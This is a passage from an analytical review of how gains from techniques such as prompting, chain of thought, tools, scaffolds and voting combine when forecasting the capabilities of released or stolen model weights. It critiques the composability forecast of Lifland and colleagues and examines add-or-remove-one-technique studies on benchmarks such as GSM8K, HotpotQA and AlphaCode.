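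### Do the separate gains multiply?

Davidson and colleagues doubt that separate gains multiply. Multiplying the higher figures for few-shot prompting, chain of thought, Toolformer and a verifier gives 26 × 9 × 20 × 26, equivalent to increasing training compute more than 120,000 times. They find it unlikely that a few methods that need little compute could improve a model that much, and conclude that returns probably diminish as a developer applies more techniques to the same task.

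They also say they can't test this, because few of the studies they reviewed report both the separate and the joint results. For example, the scores for the small Minerva model include fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning with voting, but not voting alone, so the factors in the table describe what voting adds to a fine-tuned model. In the review's results for AlphaCode, a programming system, each technique is likewise added on top of the previous ones.

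An absurdly large product shows that something is wrong with the calculation. The error could come from overlap between techniques, but it could also come from inflated separate estimates. If voting's factor on MATH is really 5, a product that uses 700 is 140 times too high even without any overlap.

One complete set of four scores was available, for the largest PaLM model on GSM8K. The model scored 56.5% alone, 58.8% with Minerva's fine-tuning, 74.4% with voting over 40 answers, and 78.5% with both. Adding the two gains in points predicts 76.7% for the pair, and adding them in log-odds predicts 76.2%, so the pair did about 2 points better than either prediction. With roughly 1,300 test questions, the standard error of that difference could be as high as 2.5 points, so the result is not evidence that the two techniques complement each other.

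If the two gains had overlapped completely, the pair would have scored 74.4%. The actual score differed from that by 4 points, somewhat more than chance usually produces, so the overlap was probably not complete. Little more can be concluded, especially since fine-tuning alone added only 2.3 points and different teams ran the two voting experiments.

### Favourable benchmarks

Davidson and colleagues warn that their own estimates are inflated because researchers choose where to test the techniques they introduce. These researchers may prefer benchmarks and metrics on which their technique does well, and they are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it favors their technique. The largest gains may therefore come from the benchmarks on which scale helps least, as with WebGPT on TruthfulQA.

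The review's own procedure adds to this, because Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest estimate when several pairs of models could supply one for the same benchmark. They also made some choices that work in the other direction, such as comparing a technique with the strongest available baseline.

Gains measured on different benchmarks can't simply be multiplied, even if each one is accurate. Suppose that on arithmetic, a calculator helps a model as much as 20 times the compute would, but it doesn't help on history questions, while a search engine gives the same gain on history and none on arithmetic. Multiplying the two figures gives 400, but a model with both tools gains a factor of 20 on each benchmark. An analyst who expected 400 would wrongly conclude that the tools' benefits overlap heavily, when they don't overlap at all.

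Chain of thought is an example of a gain that does not carry over from one benchmark to another. *To CoT or not to CoT?* reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits mainly on math and logic. On the broad MMLU exam, chain of thought barely changed accuracy unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. A gain of 9 on GSM8K is therefore almost useless for estimating what chain of thought adds to a search engine on history questions.

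A weak baseline exaggerates gains, as a favourable benchmark does. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a re-examination of papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning. The gains disappeared because the papers had given the starting models much lower scores than other researchers had found. The same problem occurs outside language models. Of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved certain equations faster than standard numerical methods, 60 had understated how well the standard methods performed. Nakano and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their own work, where carefully tuning the original browsing model removed much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning.

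Developers also tend to try many versions of a technique and report the one that scored best, but part of that version's lead is luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) used 11 openly available models to compare the reported scores of tuned systems with reference scores estimated from repeated random draws. It found that reporting the best-scoring version consistently overstated performance.

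These biases matter more for combinations than for single techniques because the errors multiply along with the gains. If two techniques each give a 5x gain on a typical benchmark but their papers report 10x, multiplying the reported gains predicts a joint gain of 100x instead of 25x. A fair test of the pair would then show only a quarter of the predicted gain, even if the techniques did not overlap at all. A discount based on such shortfalls might still produce good forecasts, but it would not measure how much the techniques interfere with each other.

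Differences in model size complicate the estimates further, because the review measures each gain at the scale the original paper used, from fewer than a billion parameters to hundreds of billions. Definitions of the gain also differ. Davidson and colleagues define it as how much more compute a plain model would need to match the improved one, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines it as how much less compute the improved method needs to match the plain one. The two definitions give the same result only if the gain is the same at every scale.

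### Later estimates

A few months after the review, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, avoided some of these problems by running its own experiment. It used 195 tasks, including programming, web research and estimation, that it had not used to develop its agents. OpenAI's training after the main training run raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and trained a reward model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the rate to 38%, but the increase from 30% could have been due to chance.

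The result suggests that gains are harder to find once a developer has trained a model well for this kind of work. But METR never gave the base model the full set of tools, so the experiment can't show how much of the tools' benefit OpenAI's training had already provided. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and warns that its 5% figure may be too low. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's simple one, so a published scaffold doesn't always produce its published gain.

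In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the compute-equivalent measure to models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, fitted S-curves to the scores of earlier models and estimated that this training was worth about a 10-fold increase in training compute, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. For Anthropic's Claude models, it divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it and attributed roughly half of the total, on a logarithmic scale, to longer thinking. For a 10-fold total, that would be a factor of about 3 each for training and thinking. As with Minerva, the division assigns the remaining gain to the last technique, so the two factors must multiply to the total.

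Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. The newer models wrote far more text per answer, improvements in ordinary training may have distorted the curves, and outsiders can only guess which older model each reasoning model came from. It adds that a very large gain may correspond to a training run that could not happen because there isn't enough text for it.

A more basic objection to giving each technique a single number is that a scaffold's effect can vary with the benchmark and the model. *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, compares 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs many of them with more than one scaffold. On one scientific programming benchmark, a specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others.

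*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found the same in a controlled experiment, where the choice of scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. Its researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. An estimate from one model may therefore be too large or too small for another, or even have the wrong sign.

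Gundlach and colleagues could not tell which parts of a scaffold were responsible, because the leaderboard records only the score and cost of each system as a whole.

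## A forecasting model that discounts for overlap

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't take them back. Other people can improve their copies with techniques nobody knew about when the developer tested the original. Someone who steals the weights can do the same. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, wanted to know how much more capable such a model becomes over the years. In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues published a first, very rough forecast.

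The forecast holds the model fixed and lets only the techniques improve, whereas in ordinary AI progress developers also keep replacing the model. For each date, Lifland and colleagues estimate the total compute-equivalent gain from the best affordable combination of techniques available by then. They took most of the gains from individual techniques from the survey by Davidson and colleagues. Few studies had measured combinations, so Lifland and colleagues judged how much the gains overlap and expressed each judgement as a number they call composability.

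### Safety buffers

The size of the total matters for a proposal in the same survey. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test a model for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available and treat the result as a lower bound, because better techniques may follow. A developer could allow for those improvements with a safety buffer, restricting the model somewhat before it reaches a dangerous level, for example by lowering the score that triggers restrictions. They cite Anthropic, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on only 10% of attempts, and set the trigger at passing half of the tasks.

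Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) also included post-training techniques in its definition of risk. A model reached the policy's third safety level if it could do certain dangerous things either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. This work could include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts, but only the best methods Anthropic knew of at the time, so a thief using methods from two years later could still get more out of the model. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, so that training could continue safely while staff ran the evaluations.

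Davidson and colleagues think a developer could use a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers extend the model and blocked risky uses. This works only while the developer controls access. If the weights are published or stolen, the buffer has to cover everything people will add later, so its size depends on how quickly the total gain grows.

### Combining techniques within a category

Within each of the survey's five categories, Lifland and colleagues add techniques roughly in order of publication and keep a running total of the gains. For each new technique, they take its gain and the total so far, raise the smaller of the two to a power between 0 and 1, called the composability exponent, and multiply the result by the larger. An exponent of 1 multiplies the gains in full, and an exponent of 0 means that the smaller gain adds nothing.

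In the prompting category, few-shot prompting has a gain of 26 and chain of thought has a gain of 3. Lifland and colleagues think the two combine to some extent but don't "stack super well", so they give the smaller gain an exponent of 0.5. The total is 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45, while full multiplication would give 78.

Raising a gain to the power 0.5 halves its logarithm, so if benchmark scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, chain of thought adds half as many points to a few-shot prompt as to a bare question. If scores follow an S-curve instead, it adds half as much in log-odds.

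The tools category starts with WebGPT's browser, which has a gain of 8. Next is RETRO, which looks up stored passages similar to the text the model is working on. Lifland and colleagues consider it very similar to WebGPT and give it a gain of 2 and an exponent of 0.2, which raises the total only to about 9. Toolformer offers some new tools and some that overlap with WebGPT. It has a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, which brings the total to about 16, compared with 112 if all three gains multiplied in full.

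When a new technique's gain is larger than the total so far, the new gain counts in full and the earlier total is discounted. The scaffolding total was 7 before adding LATS, the agent that searches through possible actions. LATS has a gain of 20, so the new total is 20 × 7^0.4, or about 44.

Solution choice has a much higher total, 161, mainly because two of its exponents are high. A verifier gives a gain of 20, and training it on feedback about each reasoning step multiplies that by 5. Multiplying the two in full is reasonable, since the factor of 5 is already the gain from improving a verifier. Lifland and colleagues give majority voting an exponent of 0.9 because they see it as largely independent of the other methods. That seems too high, because voting and a verifier both choose among sampled answers, and neither can help if all the samples are wrong.

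### Combining the categories

For the overall total, Lifland and colleagues sort the five category totals from largest to smallest and discount each one more heavily than the last:

total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

C₀ is the largest category total and C₄ the smallest. They set M, a constant between 0 and 1, at 0.6. They chose this form so that the total is never smaller than the best category's gain and the other categories bring diminishing returns.

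The next table applies the formula to their final category totals from October 2023. The exponents and factors are calculated from their figures.

| Category | Category total | Exponent | Factor in the overall total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The product is about 45,000, so according to the forecast, applying every technique known in October 2023 to a plain model would improve it as much as training it with about 45,000 times the compute.

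This figure depends heavily on M, for which Lifland and colleagues consider values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible. They fitted a growth rate for each of four values in this range. The table below shows those rates, with totals again calculated here from their category figures. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| M | Total by October 2023 | Growth per year, in orders of magnitude | Growth per year, as a factor |
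|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40 |
| 1 (no discount) | 860 million | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Over two years, the lowest rate would make a released model equivalent to one trained with 16 times the compute, and the highest would make it equivalent to one trained with about 1,600 times. A sixfold buffer to absorb new techniques, the size in Anthropic's 2023 policy, would last about 16 months at the lowest rate, nine at the middle one and six at the highest. The forecast is too uncertain for a developer to use it to choose a buffer size, but at any of these rates a sixfold buffer would be too small for weights that stay public for years.

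Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 by weighing general considerations, trying a few combinations to see which results looked right, and drawing on the exponents they had already chosen within categories. As reasons for a lower value, they note that some combinations cost too much to run and that researchers tend to publish gains from tasks where their technique does well. The second reason concerns inflated estimates of individual gains rather than overlap. One comparison with data supported a higher value.

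### The check on HotpotQA

Lifland and colleagues estimated the gains from ReAct and LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. ReAct is a scaffold in which the model alternates between writing down its thoughts and taking actions such as searches. They estimated its gain at about 4 and that of LATS at about 400. Multiplying the two in full would give 1,600, and their estimate for the pair was about 1,850, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.1. They had expected LATS to replace ReAct rather than add to it, and they took the result as evidence for raising M.

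The scores for LATS come from *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), which tested several methods with GPT-3.5 on 100 of the questions.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 32% |
| ReAct | 32% |
| Reflexion, which adds written notes on failed attempts | 51% |
| LATS without such notes | 56% |
| LATS using only chain of thought | 60% |
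| LATS | 61% |
| LATS starting with chain of thought, then switching to ReAct | 71% |

Lifland and colleagues treated the 61% as the score for LATS alone and the 71% as the score for LATS with ReAct. But ordinary LATS already uses ReAct's mixture of thoughts and actions. The version that scored 71% first tries to answer by chain of thought alone, and switches to ReAct only if that fails. The extra 10 points therefore show what the chain-of-thought attempt adds to LATS, not how LATS combines with ReAct.

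The calculation also mixes two experiments. Lifland and colleagues assumed that a 15-point improvement is worth a tenfold increase in compute. Fifteen points is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *FireAct* (2023), a study of fine-tuning for agents. They also took GPT-3.5's starting score from that study, where it answered 22.4% of 500 questions correctly when prompted directly and 31.4% with ReAct. In the LATS experiment, it scored 32% with both methods. Measured from 32%, ReAct has no gain, LATS has a gain of about 86, and the version with chain of thought has a gain of about 400.

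Davidson and colleagues also report a gain of 400 for LATS on this benchmark, but the match is coincidental and doesn't confirm the estimate. Davidson and colleagues compared the 71% version with ReAct, while Lifland and colleagues compared the 61% version with the direct score from the other study.

With 100 questions, the 10-point difference between the last two rows has a standard error of up to 7 points. Even if the comparison had involved the right techniques, it could hardly have distinguished gains that multiply fully from gains that overlap heavily.

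The same experiment includes a more useful comparison between written notes on failures and search through many possible actions. Starting from ReAct's 32%, notes alone raise the score to 51% and search alone raises it to 56%. Adding the gains in percentage points predicts 75% for both, and adding them in log-odds predicts 74%, but the actual score was 61%. The notes added 19 points without search but only 5 with it, which gives a composability exponent of 5/19, or about 0.26. The LATS paper likewise suggests that the two methods improve answers to many of the same questions.

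This result is also uncertain, because the interaction has a standard error of up to 10 points and Reflexion may differ from LATS in other ways. But it fits the low exponents that Lifland and colleagues had guessed for scaffolds (0.1 for Reflexion and 0.4 for LATS) and does not support the higher value they thought they had found.

These gains also may not carry over to real use. When LATS reaches an answer on HotpotQA, it receives feedback on whether the answer is correct and stops searching if it is. METR could not use Reflexion or LATS in its own experiment because its tasks didn't allow repeated submissions with feedback. Someone who doesn't already know the answer to a research question would get less out of LATS than the benchmark suggests.

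### Problems with the formula

Lifland and colleagues say they guessed many of the numbers, but some of the problems would remain even if every input were accurate.

The formula sets each category's discount by the size of its gain, regardless of what its techniques do. Tools come last, so all the tools together contribute a factor of only 1.4. But a search engine supplies facts that the model doesn't have, which neither voting nor a better prompt can do. If overlap depends on whether two techniques fix the same failures, tools should often have one of the smallest discounts. The factor for tools also depends on which other categories are on the list. If scaffolding were the only other category, the same tools would contribute a factor of 5.3.

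The formula can't represent some combinations. The calculator that more than doubled UL2's score alongside chain of thought would have had a gain of 1 by itself. Since 1 raised to any power is still 1, the formula would predict no benefit from adding it to the combination. The formula also can't represent interference, because adding a technique never lowers the total as long as every gain is at least 1.

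*FireAct* had already found a case where it did. The study fine-tuned models on examples of agents answering HotpotQA questions and varied the methods used in them. Adding chain-of-thought examples to ReAct examples helped GPT-3.5 and the Llama-2 models but hurt the CodeLlama models, which Meta built for programming. A mixture of ReAct, chain-of-thought and Reflexion examples was the worst choice for the two smaller CodeLlama models and the best for the largest. A single exponent for each pair of techniques can't describe results that change direction between models of the same family.

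The study also shows that the joint gain can depend on how well a system chooses between its methods. The best GPT-3.5 agent fine-tuned on a mixture of methods scored 41%. Picking the right method for each question would have given 52%, and picking at random gave about 32%. Lifland and colleagues list *FireAct* in their table and recognise it as evidence about how gains combine, but they leave the scaffolding total unchanged.

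Another difficulty is that all the gains are supposed to describe an "average task." Lifland and colleagues had five kinds of benchmark in mind: question answering, common-sense reasoning, math, coding, and collections of many tests. They started from a rule that a technique that helps on only one kind should count for a fifth of its gain. WebGPT's gain of 20 on two kinds, for example, becomes 20 × 2/5, or 8. By this rule, a technique that quadruples effective compute on one kind of task and does nothing on the others would have a gain of 0.8, as if it made the model worse. Averaging the logarithms of the gains would avoid this. With a gain of 1 on the other three kinds, WebGPT would then average 20^(2/5), or 3.3, less than half the figure in the table.

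Lifland and colleagues used the rule only as a starting point and mostly adjusted the gains case by case. They acknowledge that the average task is not well defined, and recommend analysing specific benchmarks where possible.

The total in the data category jumps from 30 to 134 without explanation. InstructGPT brings it to 30, and it should stay there after the next technique, in which a model generates its own training puzzles, because that technique has an exponent of 0. A missing row could explain the difference. A technique with a gain of 20 and an exponent of 0.5 would produce a total of 134, and Minerva's fine-tuning, which the survey covers but the table omits, came out at about the right time. Without the jump, the overall total would be about 19,000 instead of 45,000, a large change but much smaller than the effect of moving M within its defensible range.

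Costs are a more serious problem. Lifland and colleagues define a technique as something that costs at most 10% as much as the original training and makes the model at most 100 times as expensive to run, limits they describe as arbitrary. Yet their table lists the verifier at 200 times the running cost and LATS at about 160 times. If the costs multiply, using both would make each answer about 32,000 times as expensive. The total is supposed to describe an affordable combination, and this one would far exceed the limit.

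The growth rate also partly reflects increased computing time, because newer techniques, especially scaffolds, tend to use more of it than older ones. Lifland and colleagues agree that this makes their estimate too high, but they expect techniques they missed or couldn't measure to roughly offset it. They have no data on the size of either effect.

They also doubt that the growth can continue indefinitely on one model. For example, they argue that no set of techniques could make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good at competitive programming as GPT-4, and they infer that the possible gain on that task is less than a factor of 10,000. Their own total for the average task is already above that. The two figures concern different tasks and models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the comparison suggests that even M = 0.6 may discount too little.

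### Measuring instead of forecasting

The main alternative is to add techniques to a particular model and measure the result. METR's experiment, published in the same month as the forecast, had a similar motive. In its example evaluation protocol, METR suggests a safety margin for improvements that a developer might make before the next test, or that someone might make after stealing the weights. METR ran the experiment to get a rough idea of how large those improvements could be.

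METR's gains look much smaller than the forecast's. GPT-4 gained 26 points from OpenAI's later training, about as much as METR's full agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If that switch represents ten times the training compute, the 8 points from METR's own additions were equivalent to about doubling the compute. Even 16 points would be equivalent to only about four times the compute. In the forecast, adding the other four categories to a model that already has the data techniques multiplies the gain by about 270.

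The comparison is loose. METR's simple agent already had a basic scaffold and could run code, and METR did not try everything in the forecast's table. It could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, and it expected that considerable improvement was still possible. Its tasks also did not specifically test dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to improve. Even so, the gap between 2 and 270 is a good reason to doubt that published gains combine as the formula assumes once a developer has trained a model well.

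Later policies also call for measurements and arguments. The EU's code of practice for AI requires signatories to test models with at least state-of-the-art techniques, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These techniques must match what people who might misuse the model could do, and the code's examples include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer bases its recommendations for the industry on fixed safety levels and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. For the development of new biological or chemical weapons, that argument would probably have to cover what well-funded attackers could do with stolen or modified weights.

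SaferAI now also tests open models directly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given. Direct tests avoid the problems of converting scores into compute, but they measure what a model can do on the day of the test, and the original question was what people will be able to do with the same weights later.

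Lifland and colleagues thought experiments could help answer that question. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and presented their forecast as background for such experiments. They proposed running one base model on a set of benchmarks with many combinations of techniques. Much of the necessary code was already public, although they expected practical difficulties. They also suggested forecasting scores directly, preferably on tests of dangerous abilities, because compute-equivalent gains had turned out to be hard to interpret and potentially misleading. They do not seem to have published a follow-up.

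## Studies that add or remove one technique at a time

Lifland and colleagues proposed testing one model with many combinations of techniques, which takes many runs. Most researchers use one of two designs that need fewer. Some start with a plain model, add techniques in sequence and record the score after each step. Others start with a finished system and remove one part at a time. For five techniques, either design takes six runs, while testing every combination takes 32.

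Adding or removing one technique at a time takes fewer experiments because it skips most of the combinations. Each technique is therefore tested only alongside whichever others were switched on at the time, and this can change how useful it looks.

### How the order changes the credit

The invented model from earlier scores 40% alone, 60% with technique A, 55% with technique B and 72% with both. A researcher who adds A first will credit A with 20 points and B with 12, while one who adds B first will credit B with 15 and A with 17. Both have measured correctly, and either way the credits add up to the full gain of 32 points.

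A removal study starts from the 72% score with both techniques. Removing A lowers the score by 17 points and removing B lowers it by 12, the same amounts each would add if it were added last. These losses total 29 points, 3 fewer than the joint gain, so those 3 points are credited to neither technique.

The effect is larger when the joint score is further from the score expected if the gains added up. The table gives the credit in points for three possible joint scores.

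| Joint score | A added first | A added last | B added first | B added last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 72% | 20 | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| 85% | 20 | 30 | 15 | 25 |

Suppose a model scores 40% on its own, 60% with technique A and 55% with technique B. If it scores 60% with both, adding B to the original model gains 15 points, but removing B from the pair loses nothing. If some questions need both techniques and the pair scores 85%, removing A loses 30 points and removing B loses 25. Those losses add up to 55 points, although the pair gained only 45.

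In the three rows, moving either technique from first to last changes its credit by −15, −3 and +10 points respectively. This change is the interaction under the rule of adding points, and calculating it requires all four scores. A study that adds A and then B never tests B alone, and a removal study often leaves out the plain model. Five techniques can be ordered in 120 ways, and a study normally reports only one.

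### Few-shot prompting and chain of thought

Wei and colleagues put worked examples in all their chain-of-thought prompts and compared these with prompts whose examples gave only the answers. They did not report how the models did without examples.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) filled that gap by dropping the examples and beginning the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." A second prompt then asked for the final answer. *To CoT or not to CoT?* later tested the same four conditions on newer models. The table shows some of the scores on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, in percent.

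| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, with examples | Steps, no examples | Steps, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, 2022) | 10.4 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 20.1 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.0 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 40.1 | 40.6 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.8 | 32.8 | 94.1 | 94.2 |

For text-davinci-002, the order in which the two techniques are added makes little difference. Reasoning in steps adds 30 points without examples and 33 with them, while examples add 5 points to direct answers and 8 to step-by-step ones. Adding the separate gains in points gives a predicted score of 45.9% with both techniques, and adding them in log-odds gives 52.2%. The actual score, 48.7%, lies between the two, and with 1,319 questions, chance could explain its difference from either prediction.

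The result is different if we treat the phrase "Let's think step by step" and the worked examples as the two techniques. The phrase alone scored 40.7%, the worked examples alone scored 48.7%, and both together scored 51.5%. The phrase therefore adds 30 points on its own but only about 3 when the prompt already has worked examples. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the phrase alone raised the score from 17.7% to 78.7%, but adding it to worked examples changed the score from 93.0% to 92.8%. The gains overlap heavily because either technique is enough to make the model write out its steps.

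How much credit a technique gets also depends on how much of it is used. With two worked examples, text-davinci-002 scored 41.3% on GSM8K, barely more than with the phrase alone. The 8-point gain came only with all eight examples.

Adding a third technique can again change how much the others appear to contribute. For PaLM 540B, Kojima and colleagues list 43.0% for step-by-step prompting without examples and 56.9% with them, a gain of 14 points. With majority voting added, the scores were 70.1% and 74.4%, so the examples added only 4 points. Different teams ran these tests, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but a drop that large suggests that voting corrects many of the mistakes the examples would have prevented.

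Examples add much less in newer models. *To CoT or not to CoT?* tested ten models with and without examples. Adding examples to step-by-step prompts changed the GSM8K score by 3 points or less for nine of them, and on the harder MATH benchmark the average change across the ten was zero. The exception on GSM8K was Llama 3.1 70B, which gained 10.5 points. Without examples it did no better than the 8B version, which is odd for a much larger model. It may have lost points because of how it presented its answers rather than how it reasoned.

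After finding that examples mainly taught models an answer format the scoring script could read, Cheng and colleagues tested whether better examples would help. They ran Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral models on all 1,319 GSM8K questions and 5,000 MATH questions, using the corrected script. They tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, such as picking those with the most complex solutions or those closest to the question. Strong models mostly scored no higher with examples than without them. Varying the number of examples produced only a few improvements, of around 0.2 points.

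Cheng and colleagues next replaced the ordinary worked solutions with ones written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These did better than the ordinary examples, and in a few settings they beat the prompt without examples, for instance when Qwen2.5-72B was given six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max on MATH. But the models seem to have made little use of the content. In most settings, accuracy did not fall significantly when they overwrote half of the text in the examples with "XXX".

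Adding a technique can change many answers while barely changing the score. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight examples. Only 91 questions were wrong both times, so the examples corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to small changes in a prompt disturbing a model's reasoning. They are probably right, since almost any rewording will change some borderline answers. A system that always picked the correct answer when either prompt produced one would have scored 93% instead of 86%.

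Studies disagree on whether examples help weak models. Llama 2 7B still gained from examples when Cheng and colleagues used the corrected script, but in *To CoT or not to CoT?* it scored 29.6% on GSM8K without examples and 29.0% with them. That study adapted its prompts and answer extraction to each model and dataset, so some of the gain that Cheng and colleagues attributed to reasoning may still have come from format.

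### Written reasoning and tools

A calculator or search engine does a different job from a chain of thought, so there is more reason to expect the gains to add up. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the scaffold of that name, reported one of the first careful tests. The paper evaluated PaLM 540B on the HotpotQA questions and on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The scaffold lets the model search Wikipedia between its written thoughts.

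| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Search without written thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Chain of thought with voting over 21 answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Voting, then ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| ReAct, then voting if ReAct does not finish | 35.1% | 62.0% |

On FEVER, ReAct alone gained 3.8 points and voting alone gained 3.3. If these gains added up, the pair would score 64.2%, and the better of the two combinations scored 64.6%. On HotpotQA, ReAct alone lowered the score by 1.3 points, so a researcher who tried it first might have dropped it. Adding it to voting, however, raised the score by up to 1.7 points. Differences this small could be due to chance, but Yao and colleagues found that both combinations stayed ahead of voting alone as they varied the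 number of sampled answers.

The errors made with chain of thought and ReAct suggest why the two methods work well together. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method. With chain of thought, 56% of failures involved invented facts or reasoning, and 16% were reasoning errors. None of the ReAct failures involved invention, but 47% were reasoning errors, often because the model repeated the same step, and 23% came from searches that found nothing useful. More than a quarter of each method's failures were correct answers that did not match the official wording, which combining the methods could not fix.

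These combined systems answer each question with either ReAct or the vote, and they switch to the second method only when the first shows signs of failing, such as a split vote. A poor switching rule would have lost much of the benefit, as random choice did in *FireAct*.

Reasoning and search also work better together in ReAct. On FEVER, written thoughts alone lowered the score by 0.8 points and search alone raised it by 1.8, but together they raised it by 3.8. Thoughts help the model decide what to look up, and the search results give it facts to reason about.

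Fine-tuning changed the ranking of prompting methods. With the two smaller PaLM models, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA, because the models had trouble learning both reasoning and searching from a few examples. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four, so a team that compared the methods before fine-tuning and fine-tuned only the winner would have picked the wrong one.

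For math and formal logic, a tool can do much of what chain of thought does. *To CoT or not to CoT?* tested this by splitting each problem into planning and execution. On GSM8K, the model first wrote a Python program as its plan. It then either gave the answer directly, worked through the program in writing, or had a Python interpreter run it. For logic puzzles, the plan was a set of formal statements and the tool was a theorem prover.

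In many cases, a model that wrote a plan and then answered immediately got only a small part of chain of thought's benefit. Most of the benefit came from working through the plan, and an external solver did this better than the model in most settings. The paper calls chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers." On these tasks, then, a solver and written calculation overlap heavily, and a developer who already uses a solver should expect little from adding written calculation. The model still has to write a correct program. The study marked a program as wrong if the interpreter couldn't read it, and on multiple-choice questions it replaced the unreadable program with a random guess.

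The scores without tools fit this explanation. GPT-4o with chain of thought solved 95.8% of the GSM8K problems but only 60.3% of a version with larger numbers. The plan is the same in both versions and only the arithmetic is harder. Models may also have seen the original problems in training, which could explain some of the drop.

Outside math and logic, a tool can make reasoning more valuable instead of replacing it. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold for answering questions about images, with nine tools for tasks such as zooming in, finding objects, measuring depth, searching the web and running code. They tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model with a setting for how much it reasons before answering, on 26,229 questions from 22 benchmarks.

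| | Low reasoning effort | Maximum reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| With OpenVLHarness | 49.9% | 60.1% |

More reasoning adds 3.7 points without the scaffold and 10.2 with it. Adding the separate gains gives a predicted score of 53.6% for the pair, as does the log-odds rule, but the actual score is 6.5 points higher. Each score comes from a single run, but with this many questions the difference is unlikely to be chance. More reasoning can help the model choose a tool and interpret the result, but on its own it can't reveal an object too small to see or a fact the model never learned.

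Most of the effect appeared between low and medium effort, where the score with the scaffold rose from 49.9% to 56.5%. On spatial questions, the scaffold lowered the score from 56.5% to 54.5% at low effort but raised it from 57.7% to 64.2% at medium effort. Testing only at low effort would have suggested leaving the tools out for such questions.

The scaffold also has to suit the task. At medium effort, GPT-6 Luna scored 2 points lower with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, than with no scaffold. At maximum effort, it scored less than a point higher with Codex.

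### Longer sequences

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports the effect of six successive additions to a 1-billion-parameter model. For each contest problem, the system writes many programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits up to ten of the rest. The table shows the share of problems solved for different numbers of programs written.

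| Step | 1,000 programs | 100,000 programs | 1 million programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.7% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| + practice at filling in hidden words | 6.6% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| + tempering, which adjusts how sharply the model separates likely from unlikely words in training | 7.7% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| + labels for problem type and difficulty | 6.8% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| + training on which solutions are correct | 10.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
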